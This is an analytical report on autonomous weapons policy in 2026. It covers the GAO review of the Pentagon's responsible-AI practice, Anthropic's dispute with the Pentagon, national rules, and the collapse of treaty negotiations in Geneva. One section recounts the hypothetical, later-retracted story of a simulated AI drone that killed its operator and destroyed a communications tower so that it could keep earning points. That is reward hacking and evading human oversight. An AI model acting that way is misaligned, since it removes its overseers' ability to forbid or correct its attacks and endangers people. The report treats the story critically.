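The Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI are not always followed, according to a review published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different project. The projects included software that identifies targets, processes surveillance and supports tactical decisions, as NPR reports in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

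- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six "responsible AI tenets", principles from a 2021 memo on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The six projects with known risks are probably the least worrying result, because finding risks is one purpose of testing. A team that found none might have a safe product or might not have looked hard enough. The four misaligned projects are more troubling, since developers build what the requirements specify. But the tenets are nonbinding guidance, and most of the officials said they had taken at least initial steps to follow them.

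The officials' answers about monitoring may conflict with Directive 3000.09, which requires a monitoring system to be in place before fielding any weapon that needs senior approval. An official on an early project might reasonably not know yet who will run that system. If a weapon were close to deployment, the same answer would suggest that the team was not ready for the review. NPR does not say how close the three officials' projects were to deployment, or whether any of them was a weapon.

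The review shows that gaps exist, but it covered too few projects to show how common they are. The GAO looked at ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, or about 3 per cent. Even if it had chosen the ten at random, a result of three in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

A shortage of staff may explain some of them. The officials told the auditors that they needed more access to people who understood the guidelines. The Pentagon's responsible AI division received permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage and define the oversight office's duties more clearly. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

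### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic provides AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, and its model Claude ranks targets inside the Maven system. According to NDTV, the company fell out with the Pentagon because it insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force and that the technology is not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons".

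Anthropic's point about reliability could stop applying if the technology improves, and tests could help settle it. Its demand for a final human decision is a matter of principle and goes further than Directive 3000.09. Taken literally, this demand would rule out using Anthropic's software even for a weapon that the Pentagon's senior reviewers had approved.

The government's June memorandum does not name Anthropic, but it calls for contract terms or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops rely on. The stated aim is to protect those troops and keep their tools available when they matter most. The White House also says its policy safeguards the constitutional chain of command, in which elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military decisions.

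The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower than that, because it covers only repeated conduct and lets agencies grant exceptions for up to a year.

The government has a strong argument against a supplier that could switch off software during an operation, but a weaker one against a supplier that declares in advance that its product is unfit for a particular use. A company may know its software's faults better than the buyer does, and forcing it to sell for that use would not make the software more reliable. Still, a limit in one company's contract is a poor substitute for a public rule, because it covers only that company's products and the Pentagon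 can turn to a competitor. The memorandum encourages this by calling for a diverse range of suppliers.

The two sides may disagree less about present weapons than about future ones. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that is true, a ban on using Claude for that purpose would change little today. But the new targeting doctrine describes more autonomy in the future, and a contract signed now could restrict what the armed forces do later.

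### Britain, Ukraine, Israel, China and Russia

British policy appears stricter than American policy on the choice of target. In June 2026 Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that British defence officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans should always choose targets. Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. The British requirement may already allow more than it seems to, because Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search an area for armoured vehicles and pick one itself, which would make it autonomous under the US definition. This is consistent with a rule that humans choose targets only if choosing the area and the type of vehicle counts as choosing the target.

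For the other countries, the public evidence described in earlier sections consists of official statements, a treaty proposal and wreckage. It includes no published rule like Directive 3000.09.

Ukraine's defence ministry has said that a human still decides whether its AI-guided drones strike, but it was describing drones in a test, so the statement may not bind every unit. The Israeli army says its analysts must independently verify that each target its software proposes is lawful. This rule applies to preparing strikes, so it does not cover an Iron Dome battery in automatic mode or a Harpy that finds a radar after launch.

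China has told other states which weapons it thinks a treaty should forbid, but that negotiating position is not an order to its own troops. Russia's V2U drones apparently have no link to an operator. If soldiers launch them to search for targets, either Russian rules do not require a person to approve each attack or the soldiers are ignoring the rules, and wreckage cannot show which is true.

### Speed, jamming and adversaries

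Officials who want looser rules most often cite the need for speed. At SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth said that the risks of the Pentagon adopting AI too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend. The targeting doctrine instead discusses speed in battle, and predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

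The case for speed in battle is strongest when a missile is seconds away, but Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised defences against such attacks from senior review. Exempting weapons that search for lorries or radars would need a different argument. When procurement must move quickly, the review can already be waived for urgent military need. Officials who find the review too slow would have to show that it has delayed useful weapons, which is hard for outsiders to judge because of the secrecy around the reviews.

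Jamming is a better reason to let software choose targets, because a pilot who loses the link cannot choose them. American forces would not need a new rule for this, since the directive allows weapons that work without a link if senior officials approve them. Jamming is a bigger problem for a country that requires a human to choose the target, as Britain reportedly does, although fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance can overcome some jamming while still letting a human choose.

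A British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." This may well be true of some of them. Whether Britain should follow depends on how much an army gains by letting software choose targets, and there is little public evidence on that. The higher hit rates reported from Ukraine came from terminal guidance, not from removing the pilot's choice of target. Even if an enemy disregards human control, an army's own software gets no better at telling a tank from a tractor, and its commanders are still bound by the law. A senior American special operations officer quoted by Semafor was more careful than the British official, saying that troops must make sure AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

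## Why do some officials call the warnings exaggerated?

Officials who play down the danger of autonomous weapons tend to argue that real weapons look nothing like the ones the public imagines. They rarely deny that such weapons could be dangerous. In April 2019 France's defence minister, Florence Parly, said that the Terminator, the humanlike killing machine of the 1984 film, would not be marching in the 14 July military parade. She added that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond all human control.

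Her promise ruled out only weapons that escape all human control. France could still buy a radar-seeking munition that searches a strip of desert, because its crew chooses the strip.

### What the officials get right

Automatic guns have defended warships for decades, mostly against missiles and with a crew watching. Michael Horowitz, a former defence official, said in a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review that many objections to autonomous weapons don't account for the technology armed forces already use. He expected American forces to use more advanced versions where commanders had decided to use force and had legal clearance.

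In 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called for new rules, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously. But neither organisation had confirmed the use of such weapons on the battlefield, according to *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules*, a notice from the International Center for Transitional Justice.

This description of narrow, supervised weapons fits most of those in service, but not all. Operators can't call off an attack by the original Harpy, and Russia's V2U drones apparently have no link to an operator. American officials can vouch only for American weapons. Horowitz is right that autonomy in weapons is old, but a good record with ships' guns is little evidence of how weapons that search for targets over land will perform.

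### What the Pentagon's assurance covers

In June 2026 a Pentagon official said the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is fairly accurate for the Maven targeting software, if the people who approve the targets it proposes do more than confirm the list.

The statement poorly describes the Navy's Phalanx guns, which in automatic mode pick an object and fire at it. The official could reply that the Phalanx follows fixed rules and therefore isn't AI. But in a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States explained that its definition depends on whether people "can rely on the weapon systems to select and engage targets", regardless of how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is. By that definition the Pentagon has owned autonomous weapons for decades, and its statement is true only because the word "AI" excludes them.

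An older assurance has the same weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) cites the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, as saying that the United States developed lethal autonomous weapons in the 1980s but no longer has any in its inventory. The board must have left out ships' guns such as the Phalanx, perhaps because they mainly shoot at missiles. But the Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats, which may have people aboard.

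The official also told Bloomberg, in the report that NDTV carried, that commanders remain "in charge of every decision". When the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to help with targeting, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, similarly promised that the network would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". Neither official gave figures that would let outsiders test these promises, such as the share of proposed targets that officers reject.

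### Is existing law enough?

American diplomats have argued for years that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons. A 2017 American working paper on the Department of Defense's website calls that law a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. In December 2021 Josh Dorosin, a State Department official, told a meeting in Geneva that the United States preferred a non-binding code of conduct to a treaty, according to Common Dreams (2021). But most of the states in the expert group had called for a binding instrument that autumn, Human Rights Watch (2021) reported.

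The United States opposes a treaty partly on practical grounds. In March 2023 a State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that treaty talks were "likely to fail" while states disagreed fundamentally about their purpose. The spokesperson said the group should first clarify how existing law restricts autonomous weapons, building on a proposal by the United States and five allies. For the November 2026 conference, the United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument. According to the Bulgarian site Actualno (2026), which relayed a Newsweek report, it argued that states could adopt and update such rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it.

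The argument about speed is hard to reconcile with a five-year plan. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted states to negotiate a binding protocol under a one-year mandate. Ratification would take longer, and states could probably amend guidelines more easily. The second argument is correct, since a treaty binds only the countries that join it, but a non-binding instrument would not bind even those countries.

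Everyone in this dispute can accept that existing law applies. The eleven principles that the Geneva group adopted in 2019 include that rule, and also the rule that people cannot hand their responsibility to machines. What the law requires in a particular case is less settled. The United States (2020) noted in a commentary on those principles that this often depends on how forces use a weapon. That is a fair point, because the same munition might be lawful over open sea but unlawful over a town.

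However, American representatives also said in March 2025 and March 2026 that existing law does not require a fixed standard of human control, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis published by West Point's Lieber Institute. If that is right, an army could obey the law without meeting the standard that campaigners want, so pointing to existing law doesn't answer their call for a new rule.

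Other delegations have replied in much the same way. In March 2026, Pakistan argued that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether its wording already appears in the law (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Austria told an earlier session that adding to the law is the job of states (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). In the same report, Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, points out that the convention's drafters did not foresee weapons with so much autonomy. According to a United Nations transcript of the talks, Panama's delegate objected that the law of armed conflict is not the only branch of law that applies in war.

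The American delegation also rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations considered this too weak, with some reason, because good faith describes a person's intentions, not their power over a weapon. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 presumably acted in good faith, but waiting a minute and having better information would have done more to protect the airmen.

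### Can automation make force more precise?

At the UN in 2026, American officials said that AI and automation can "make the use of force more precise and accurate". One of them said, "Human judgment and control in armed conflict are often flawed, even when legally compliant", and warned against a standard that would stigmatise innovation.

American diplomats have long promoted this idea. *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a US statement to the Geneva talks, presents the technology's humanitarian opportunities as potentially just as important as its risks. In its paper for the November 2026 conference, the United States argued that states' experience shows weapons with suitable autonomous functions can be less dangerous to civilians than weapons without them.

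Some autonomous functions can clearly reduce civilian harm. If guidance brings a warhead within one metre of its aim point instead of thirty, a much smaller charge may be enough, and people in the next building may survive. A mine that disables itself after a month is less likely to kill a farmer years later. Software that compares several sources of information might also reveal that one of them is wrong.

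The dispute, however, is over whether software should choose targets, and a comparison with weapons that lack such functions does not address that. An unguided shell is less precise than a guided drone, but the drone can be just as precise when a pilot has marked its target. To justify letting software choose, officials would have to show that it chooses better than the pilot, and accuracy on impact is not evidence of that. The missile strike on the school in Minab hit a building that the American database wrongly listed as a naval facility, so more accurate guidance would not have spared the children.

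Greater precision can also encourage more strikes. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a week and kills 20 civilians. New software then halves the deaths per strike but lets the army find targets three times as fast. The army now carries out 300 strikes a week and kills 30 civilians, so civilian deaths rise by half even though each strike is safer. These figures are invented, but the American military has boasted that AI tools greatly increased the pace of its strikes in Iran.

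The Lieber Institute's analysis raises a related doubt about Gaza, citing reports that Israel's Lavender system produced tens of thousands of potential targets with an error rate of about 10 per cent, and that the army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking fighter. Israel disputes much of this, and the analysis acknowledges that Israel's systems and rules differ markedly from American doctrine. If the reports are broadly accurate, the number of civilian deaths depended more on how many commanders would accept than on how precisely the weapons hit.

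Human judgment is often flawed, as the USS *Vincennes* showed when it shot down an Iranian airliner. But people also write the target profile, choose the area and decide how many errors to tolerate, so a weapon that selects its own targets can still carry out a human mistake. It may also make mistakes of its own. Ryan Gariepy, a Canadian engineer who founded Clearpath Robotics, said in a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review that the technology isn't ready and that such systems "fail in unexpected ways".

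The claim that human judgment is so unreliable also weakens the Pentagon's assurance that such judgment remains central to every targeting decision. Officials could answer that machines should measure and track while people weigh civilian lives against military advantage. That division of labour would be sensible, but officials would then have to say which decisions must stay with people, and their delegation has resisted a fixed standard for this.

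### The film *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, helped make it, and campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva. In the film, a company executive demonstrates a drone that fits in his palm. It recognises a face, flies at the person's head and detonates a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers later use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students.

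Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, criticised the film a month later in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He accepted that much of the technology was within reach, but doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill civilians or that terrorists would obtain them in great numbers. He also thought someone would probably find a defence, noting that armies were already working on ways to jam and shoot down small drones and that even chicken wire could stop one.

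Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They were mainly worried about scale, because a few people could launch thousands of autonomous drones, whereas each rifle needs a person to fire it. They thought a treaty could prevent mass production, and they were much less confident than Scharre that defences would protect the public.

The war in Ukraine has since supported parts of both arguments. Factories now make small explosive drones by the million, and some have hit civilians. But the two armies build them mainly to fight each other, and both have developed defences. Jamming, one of the defences Scharre mentioned, works against drones that need a pilot's signal. It would not stop the drones in the film, which don't need a signal, but a net would work against both kinds.

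The film *Slaughterbots* centers on a tiny drone that identifies a particular person and kills them without an operator. No such drone appears in any of the suspected autonomous attacks for which there is public evidence, and the film would have badly misled anyone who took it as a picture of weapons then in service. Its warning about huge numbers of cheap weapons was much closer to what happened.

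### The drone that was said to have killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator could forbid an attack, and the simulated drone killed the operator because these refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give orders.

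News of the simulation spread worldwide within days. The Air Force denied ever running one. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never tried it, but he still considered the outcome plausible.

No software ran, so the story is not evidence of how any weapon behaves. It does raise a reasonable concern about future weapons that plan their own actions. Software trained to gain points only for destroyed targets may find ways to earn them that its designers neither wanted nor foresaw. This concern has little bearing on the Phalanx or the Harpy, which follow fixed rules, or on a Ukrainian drone that tracks the lorry its pilot marked. Nothing public suggests that any of these weapons could work out how to get round its operator.

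### Correcting errors and resisting limits

The Air Force's denial corrected a factual error, and the correction is accurate whether or not one supports a treaty. Scharre's criticism of the film's plot could also be checked, and events have partly confirmed it. But when the American delegation opposed a standard of human control, it was arguing about what the rules should be, which can't be settled by disproving myths.

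The two are easy to confuse because one official can do both in a single speech. Parly's joke corrected a false image of French weapons, while her promise left France free to acquire most kinds of autonomous weapon. The campaigners' case does not depend on the Terminator. In November 2026, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International based her call for a treaty on reports that armed forces were already testing, integrating and deploying autonomous weapons. Those reports vary in quality, but an official who wanted to rebut them would have to discuss the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia or the test near Chasiv Yar.

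Some officers, including the American special operations officer whom Semafor quoted, are worried about the weapons themselves. Hamilton told his story at a conference while warning against relying too much on AI, which he said was easy to deceive. In its new targeting doctrine, the Pentagon shows interest in autonomous systems but tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Soldiers also have reason to be cautious because a weapon that picks the wrong target may attack them.

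The Lieber Institute's analysis suggests how officials could keep the flexibility they want and still accept limits. It takes the American position seriously but concludes that it needs minimum procedures for review, software whose workings people can follow, and stricter control over the riskiest functions. A counter-drone gun under heavy attack might then need less human input at the time than a loitering munition over a city. The flexible standards that American officials prefer already allow for this difference.

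## Why do advocates say that time is short?

Advocates of a treaty also want limits that depend on the weapon and the place, but they want them in binding law soon. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls such weapons "already a reality" and warns that their risks will be far harder to contain once armies deploy them widely. Three days before states met in Geneva in November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said that safeguards would become harder to establish the longer the world waited, "and it may be too late", Common Dreams reported.

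The main advocates agree that there should be a treaty but differ over its contents and how to get it. The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, and it asked states to add a protocol to the CCW. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch asks for more, including rules for police as well as armies and a forum where states can decide by vote.

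Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 organisations that Human Rights Watch helped to found, demanded that states finish negotiating within a year. It urged them to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty.

According to the ICRC (2021), 4,502 researchers in AI and robotics signed the Future of Life Institute's open letters of 2015 and 2017. The institute also published a poll in October 2026 in which 94 per cent of the Britons surveyed favoured a treaty on AI weapons, according to Løvold. The result gives little idea of which weapons people would ban.

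### Should a machine decide who dies?

Türk argues that machines must never make decisions over life and death. Human Rights Watch objects that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it ends. A weapon that targets people has to recognise them by what its sensors can measure, such as weight, heat or sound. The organisation calls this reduction of people to data "digital dehumanization".

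This objection does not depend on how often the weapon makes mistakes. Human Rights Watch accepts that soldiers and police officers also violate people's rights, sometimes egregiously, but points out that they can respect them too. It would presumably still object to an autonomous weapon that killed half as many civilians as soldiers do.

Critics can reply that a soldier killed by an artillery shell also dies without anyone having considered them as a person. The gunner at least chose to hit that place at that moment, while the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a description of the target and lets the weapon find whoever fits it. But the two cases differ only in degree, since the user also chooses an area and a time.

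The argument is strongest against weapons that identify people and very weak against a gun that shoots down missiles. Similarly, the ICRC thought in 2018 that ethical concerns might rule out weapons that target people, and might also limit those that target equipment if destroying it would endanger lives.

The ICRC also answers promises of more precise and humane weapons by pointing to "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" in today's most technologically sophisticated wars. Those wars show that advanced technology alone does not protect civilians, though civilians might not have fared any better without it.

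### Who answers for a mistake?

If an autonomous drone destroys a bus that its software wrongly classified as a troop carrier, a prosecutor may struggle to convict anyone. The soldier who launched it can say that they didn't select the bus and couldn't have foreseen the mistake. The programmers finished their work long before, and Human Rights Watch sees legal obstacles to suing them or the manufacturer. If nobody can find out why the software selected the bus, showing who was careless is also hard. Human Rights Watch calls this an accountability gap and argues that it would deprive victims of their right to a remedy.

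The gap is narrower than it first appears. The principles the Geneva group adopted in 2019 keep responsibility with people, and the state that sent the drone remains answerable for it under international law. A court could also judge the decision to launch, for example if a commander released a drone over a busy road knowing that it confuses buses with troop carriers.

That only works if the commander knew or should have known about the fault. Unpredictable weapons are therefore the most likely to leave no one responsible.

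Responsibility can also be unclear when people are in charge. Several people each contributed to the error that led to the American strike on the school in Minab, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not clarify who is responsible in such cases.

### Armed groups and police

The ICRC expects armed groups and criminal organisations to get hold of autonomous weapons and use them unlawfully. Human rights groups told WGCU that the technology is becoming cheaper and easier to use. WGCU's report gives the example of a swarm of drones programmed to kill everyone in a red sweater or everyone carrying a poster. The Future of Life Institute's film *Slaughterbots* dramatised the same fear.

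Cost may indeed be a weak barrier, since the Nvidia computers in Russia's drones are civilian products. But government forces carried out every suspected autonomous attack described earlier. A treaty could make autonomous weapons scarcer by stopping states from mass-producing and exporting them, though it would do less to stop a group from adapting a civilian drone. Türk nevertheless thinks that banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people is the most effective way for states to keep them away from unauthorised users.

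The concern about police rests on law that is stricter than the law of war. In war, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, but police officers may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, so they have to judge what a particular person is about to do. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine would miss clues such as tone of voice and could not calm anyone by talking to them. A frightened person might also behave oddly in front of a machine, which could mistake the fear for a threat. The prospect of facing such weapons could keep people away from protests.

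These are predictions about weapons police might buy, not reports of actual cases. They are why Human Rights Watch wants a treaty based on human rights law as well as the law of armed conflict, which has been the main focus of the Geneva talks.

### Will armies refuse to give them up?

Advocates say that time is short mainly because they fear armies will come to depend on these weapons. An army that has replaced pilots with software and built its plans around that software would lose far more from a ban than one that has bought nothing. The ICRC adds that early rules would spare manufacturers costly redesigns.

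Votes at the UN offer some support for this. In December 2023 the United States was one of 152 countries that backed a General Assembly resolution confirming that autonomous weapons must respect the laws of war. In October 2026 it voted against another resolution on these weapons, but that one called for negotiations, which the United States had resisted for years. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months (Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Dependence on the weapons could explain this, but so could the Trump administration's general distrust of international law.

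Elsewhere, support for negotiations grew as the weapons spread. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later there were 76, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Delay has therefore not made agreement harder for every state, but the United States and Russia are still not among the supporters.

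### What the ICRC would ban and restrict

The ICRC proposes to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. States would restrict all others by limiting the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. The ICRC's president at the time made essentially the same proposal five years earlier (Maurer (2021), in *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*).

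The ICRC's paper does not apply these rules to particular weapons, so the entries in the table are inferences from its wording.

| Weapon | Would it be banned? | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing automatically at missiles | No | Little, since crews already limit when and where it fires |
| The same gun firing automatically at fast boats | Probably not, since it targets the boat and not the people aboard | Navies might have to switch this mode off near ferries and fishing boats |
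| Harpy | Probably not | Shorter searches over smaller areas, away from civilians |
| Drone that picks vehicles by their image | Only if states judge it unpredictable | If allowed, use only where there is little or no civilian traffic |
| Drone that picks people | Yes | Forces could no longer use it to select people |
| Drone that follows a target its pilot marked | No; it falls outside the ICRC's definition | Nothing |

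A treaty would mostly write current practice into law for the ship's gun. The Harpy's owners would lose more, since part of its value is its ability to search for hours deep in enemy territory. Negotiators would have to decide how long a weapon may search and over how large an area, and the ICRC's paper gives no figures.

The hardest case is the drone that picks vehicles, because much depends on what "unpredictable" means. If its software no longer learns after launch, it will normally classify the same image the same way, so its maker could call it predictable. But its users cannot know what its camera will record, and in the Dutch test on footage from Ukraine, one model's accuracy varied widely between videos.

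Türk's version would probably ban the drone. He wants to prohibit weapons whose functions and effects users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026). Nobody can fully explain why a neural network identified a particular shape as a tank. Read strictly, his ban would cover almost any weapon that chooses its own targets by image recognition, even if it were used in an empty desert.

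A ban on targeting people would be hard to check. The Ukrainian ZIR kit can classify both infantry and lorries, so whether a drone with such software targets people may depend on a setting. Inspectors can count the landmines in a depot, but they can't tell from the outside of a drone which targets its software will accept. The ICRC's paper proposes no method of inspection. Signatories might have to rely on one another's word and, when something went wrong, on evidence from wreckage.

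### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 5 September 2026, the expert group in Geneva finished three years of work on the "elements" of a possible instrument. All 128 parties to the CCW accepted its report. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, treats human control and judgment as necessary for obeying the law, and restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, called the result a breakthrough (The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026)).

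Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability or reliability. Dropping predictability matters to the ICRC in particular, because half of its proposed ban depends on it. The final version also refers only to the law of armed conflict, which leaves out police use. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing the Washington Post, says that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They also removed a requirement for people to review targets that AI had identified.

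On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. An "instrument" need not be a treaty, so a state could vote in favour and still prefer voluntary guidelines. Britain, for instance, declined to back a binding treaty shortly before the November conference, according to a Scottish newspaper that Common Dreams cites.

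The conference opened on 16 November with several proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The United States wanted five years of work on non-binding guidelines. In September, Russia, India and Turkey had supported the US view that existing law provides a framework.

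*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority supported negotiating a protocol by 2028. But Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. On the last night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and then any commitment that the result would be binding. At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

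The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November (Bot Mutiny, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026, citing the Guardian). States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The expert group can also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol, according to Anews.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold considers the process non-committal because the United States or Russia can still veto binding rules.

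They could have done that under the stronger mandate too. Any protocol would have needed consensus at the end, so Russia would have kept its veto even if the mandate had said "negotiate". Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because the experts no longer have instructions to include any. But the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the experts would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, Yeni Şafak reports.

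By September, 70 of the CCW's 128 parties had supported moving to negotiations. That is enough to win a simple majority vote, but the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Its last new protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Consensus does have an advantage for advocates, because any rules it produced would have the consent of the countries that make the most advanced weapons. States could probably agree on stronger rules by voting, but Russia and the United States could then refuse to join.

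### Which warnings came true?

The first prominent warnings date from 2010 to 2013. According to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), these warnings relied on predictions about technology, because the autonomous weapons of the time had caused little public concern. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that drones and automatic defences like ships' guns pointed towards weapons with far more autonomy. It was right about the direction, because Russia has very probably fielded a drone that chooses its own targets.

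In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, warned that if states waited too long, the matter would "quite literally, be taken out of human hands". So far this has come true only in part, since people still choose the target in most known drone strikes. There is no public evidence that armed groups or police forces have used a drone that chooses its own targets, but this is weak reassurance because autonomous attacks are hard to prove.

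Advocates have also announced several deadlines. The ICRC described both the CCW's 2021 review conference and the next one as missed opportunities. The UN and ICRC's *Joint call by the UN Secretary General* asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. WGCU reports that supporters of controls saw the November conference as the last best chance to agree rules. That chance has now passed, and the same states will be working on a text until 2028.

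A sceptic could conclude that advocates keep moving the deadline. They have not said what would show that it had passed, and they disagree about how close it is. In June the ICRC declared that autonomous weapons were already here. In November some experts told WGCU that weapons able to choose targets and decide to kill were still months away. They were probably using different definitions, but the disagreement makes it hard to test the claim that time is running out.

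A ban on drones that pick their own human targets still became harder to agree on in the five years between the two conferences. In 2021 most armies had no such drones, so a ban would not have required them to give any up. By 2026 Russia had apparently sent drones without a control link into combat, and Ukraine was testing its own in occupied Crimea. The evidence better supports the claim that rules become harder to agree on over time than the claim that agreement will soon be impossible.

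### Blinding lasers and landmines

The ICRC's favourite precedent is the 1995 CCW protocol that bans blinding laser weapons. States adopted it by consensus before the weapons came into wide use. The protocol shows that the CCW can act early and that states can forbid one use of a technology and keep the others. Armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A ban on drones that target people would work in a similar way.

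But blinding lasers were probably easy to give up. Armies had other ways to stop enemy soldiers, and few had plans that depended on blinding them. Drones that find soldiers by themselves would be far more useful to an army that is short of pilots and faces heavy jamming. It is also unclear how much the protocol achieved, since armies might not have adopted the lasers even without it.

A treaty can ban a weapon that is already in wide use. Armies had laid anti-personnel landmines for decades before most states banned them in 1997. The mines killed and maimed many civilians in the meantime, which is a good reason to act sooner on autonomous weapons, but it does not show that later action is impossible.

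The ban also came about outside the UN talks, after some countries lost patience with the consensus rule. According to WGCU, the United States never ratified it but gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty can therefore influence a country that refuses to join, though the effect may not last when states feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty.

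Countries that want rules on autonomous weapons could take the same route. Løvold thinks they now have to, and in 2025 Human Rights Watch already favoured a forum with voting. The ICRC asked for a protocol within the CCW, but since the conference it has urged states to "find a way" to negotiate and has not named a forum. A separate treaty could come sooner and include real bans, but Russia, whose drones are among the main reasons for the hurry, would almost certainly stay out.
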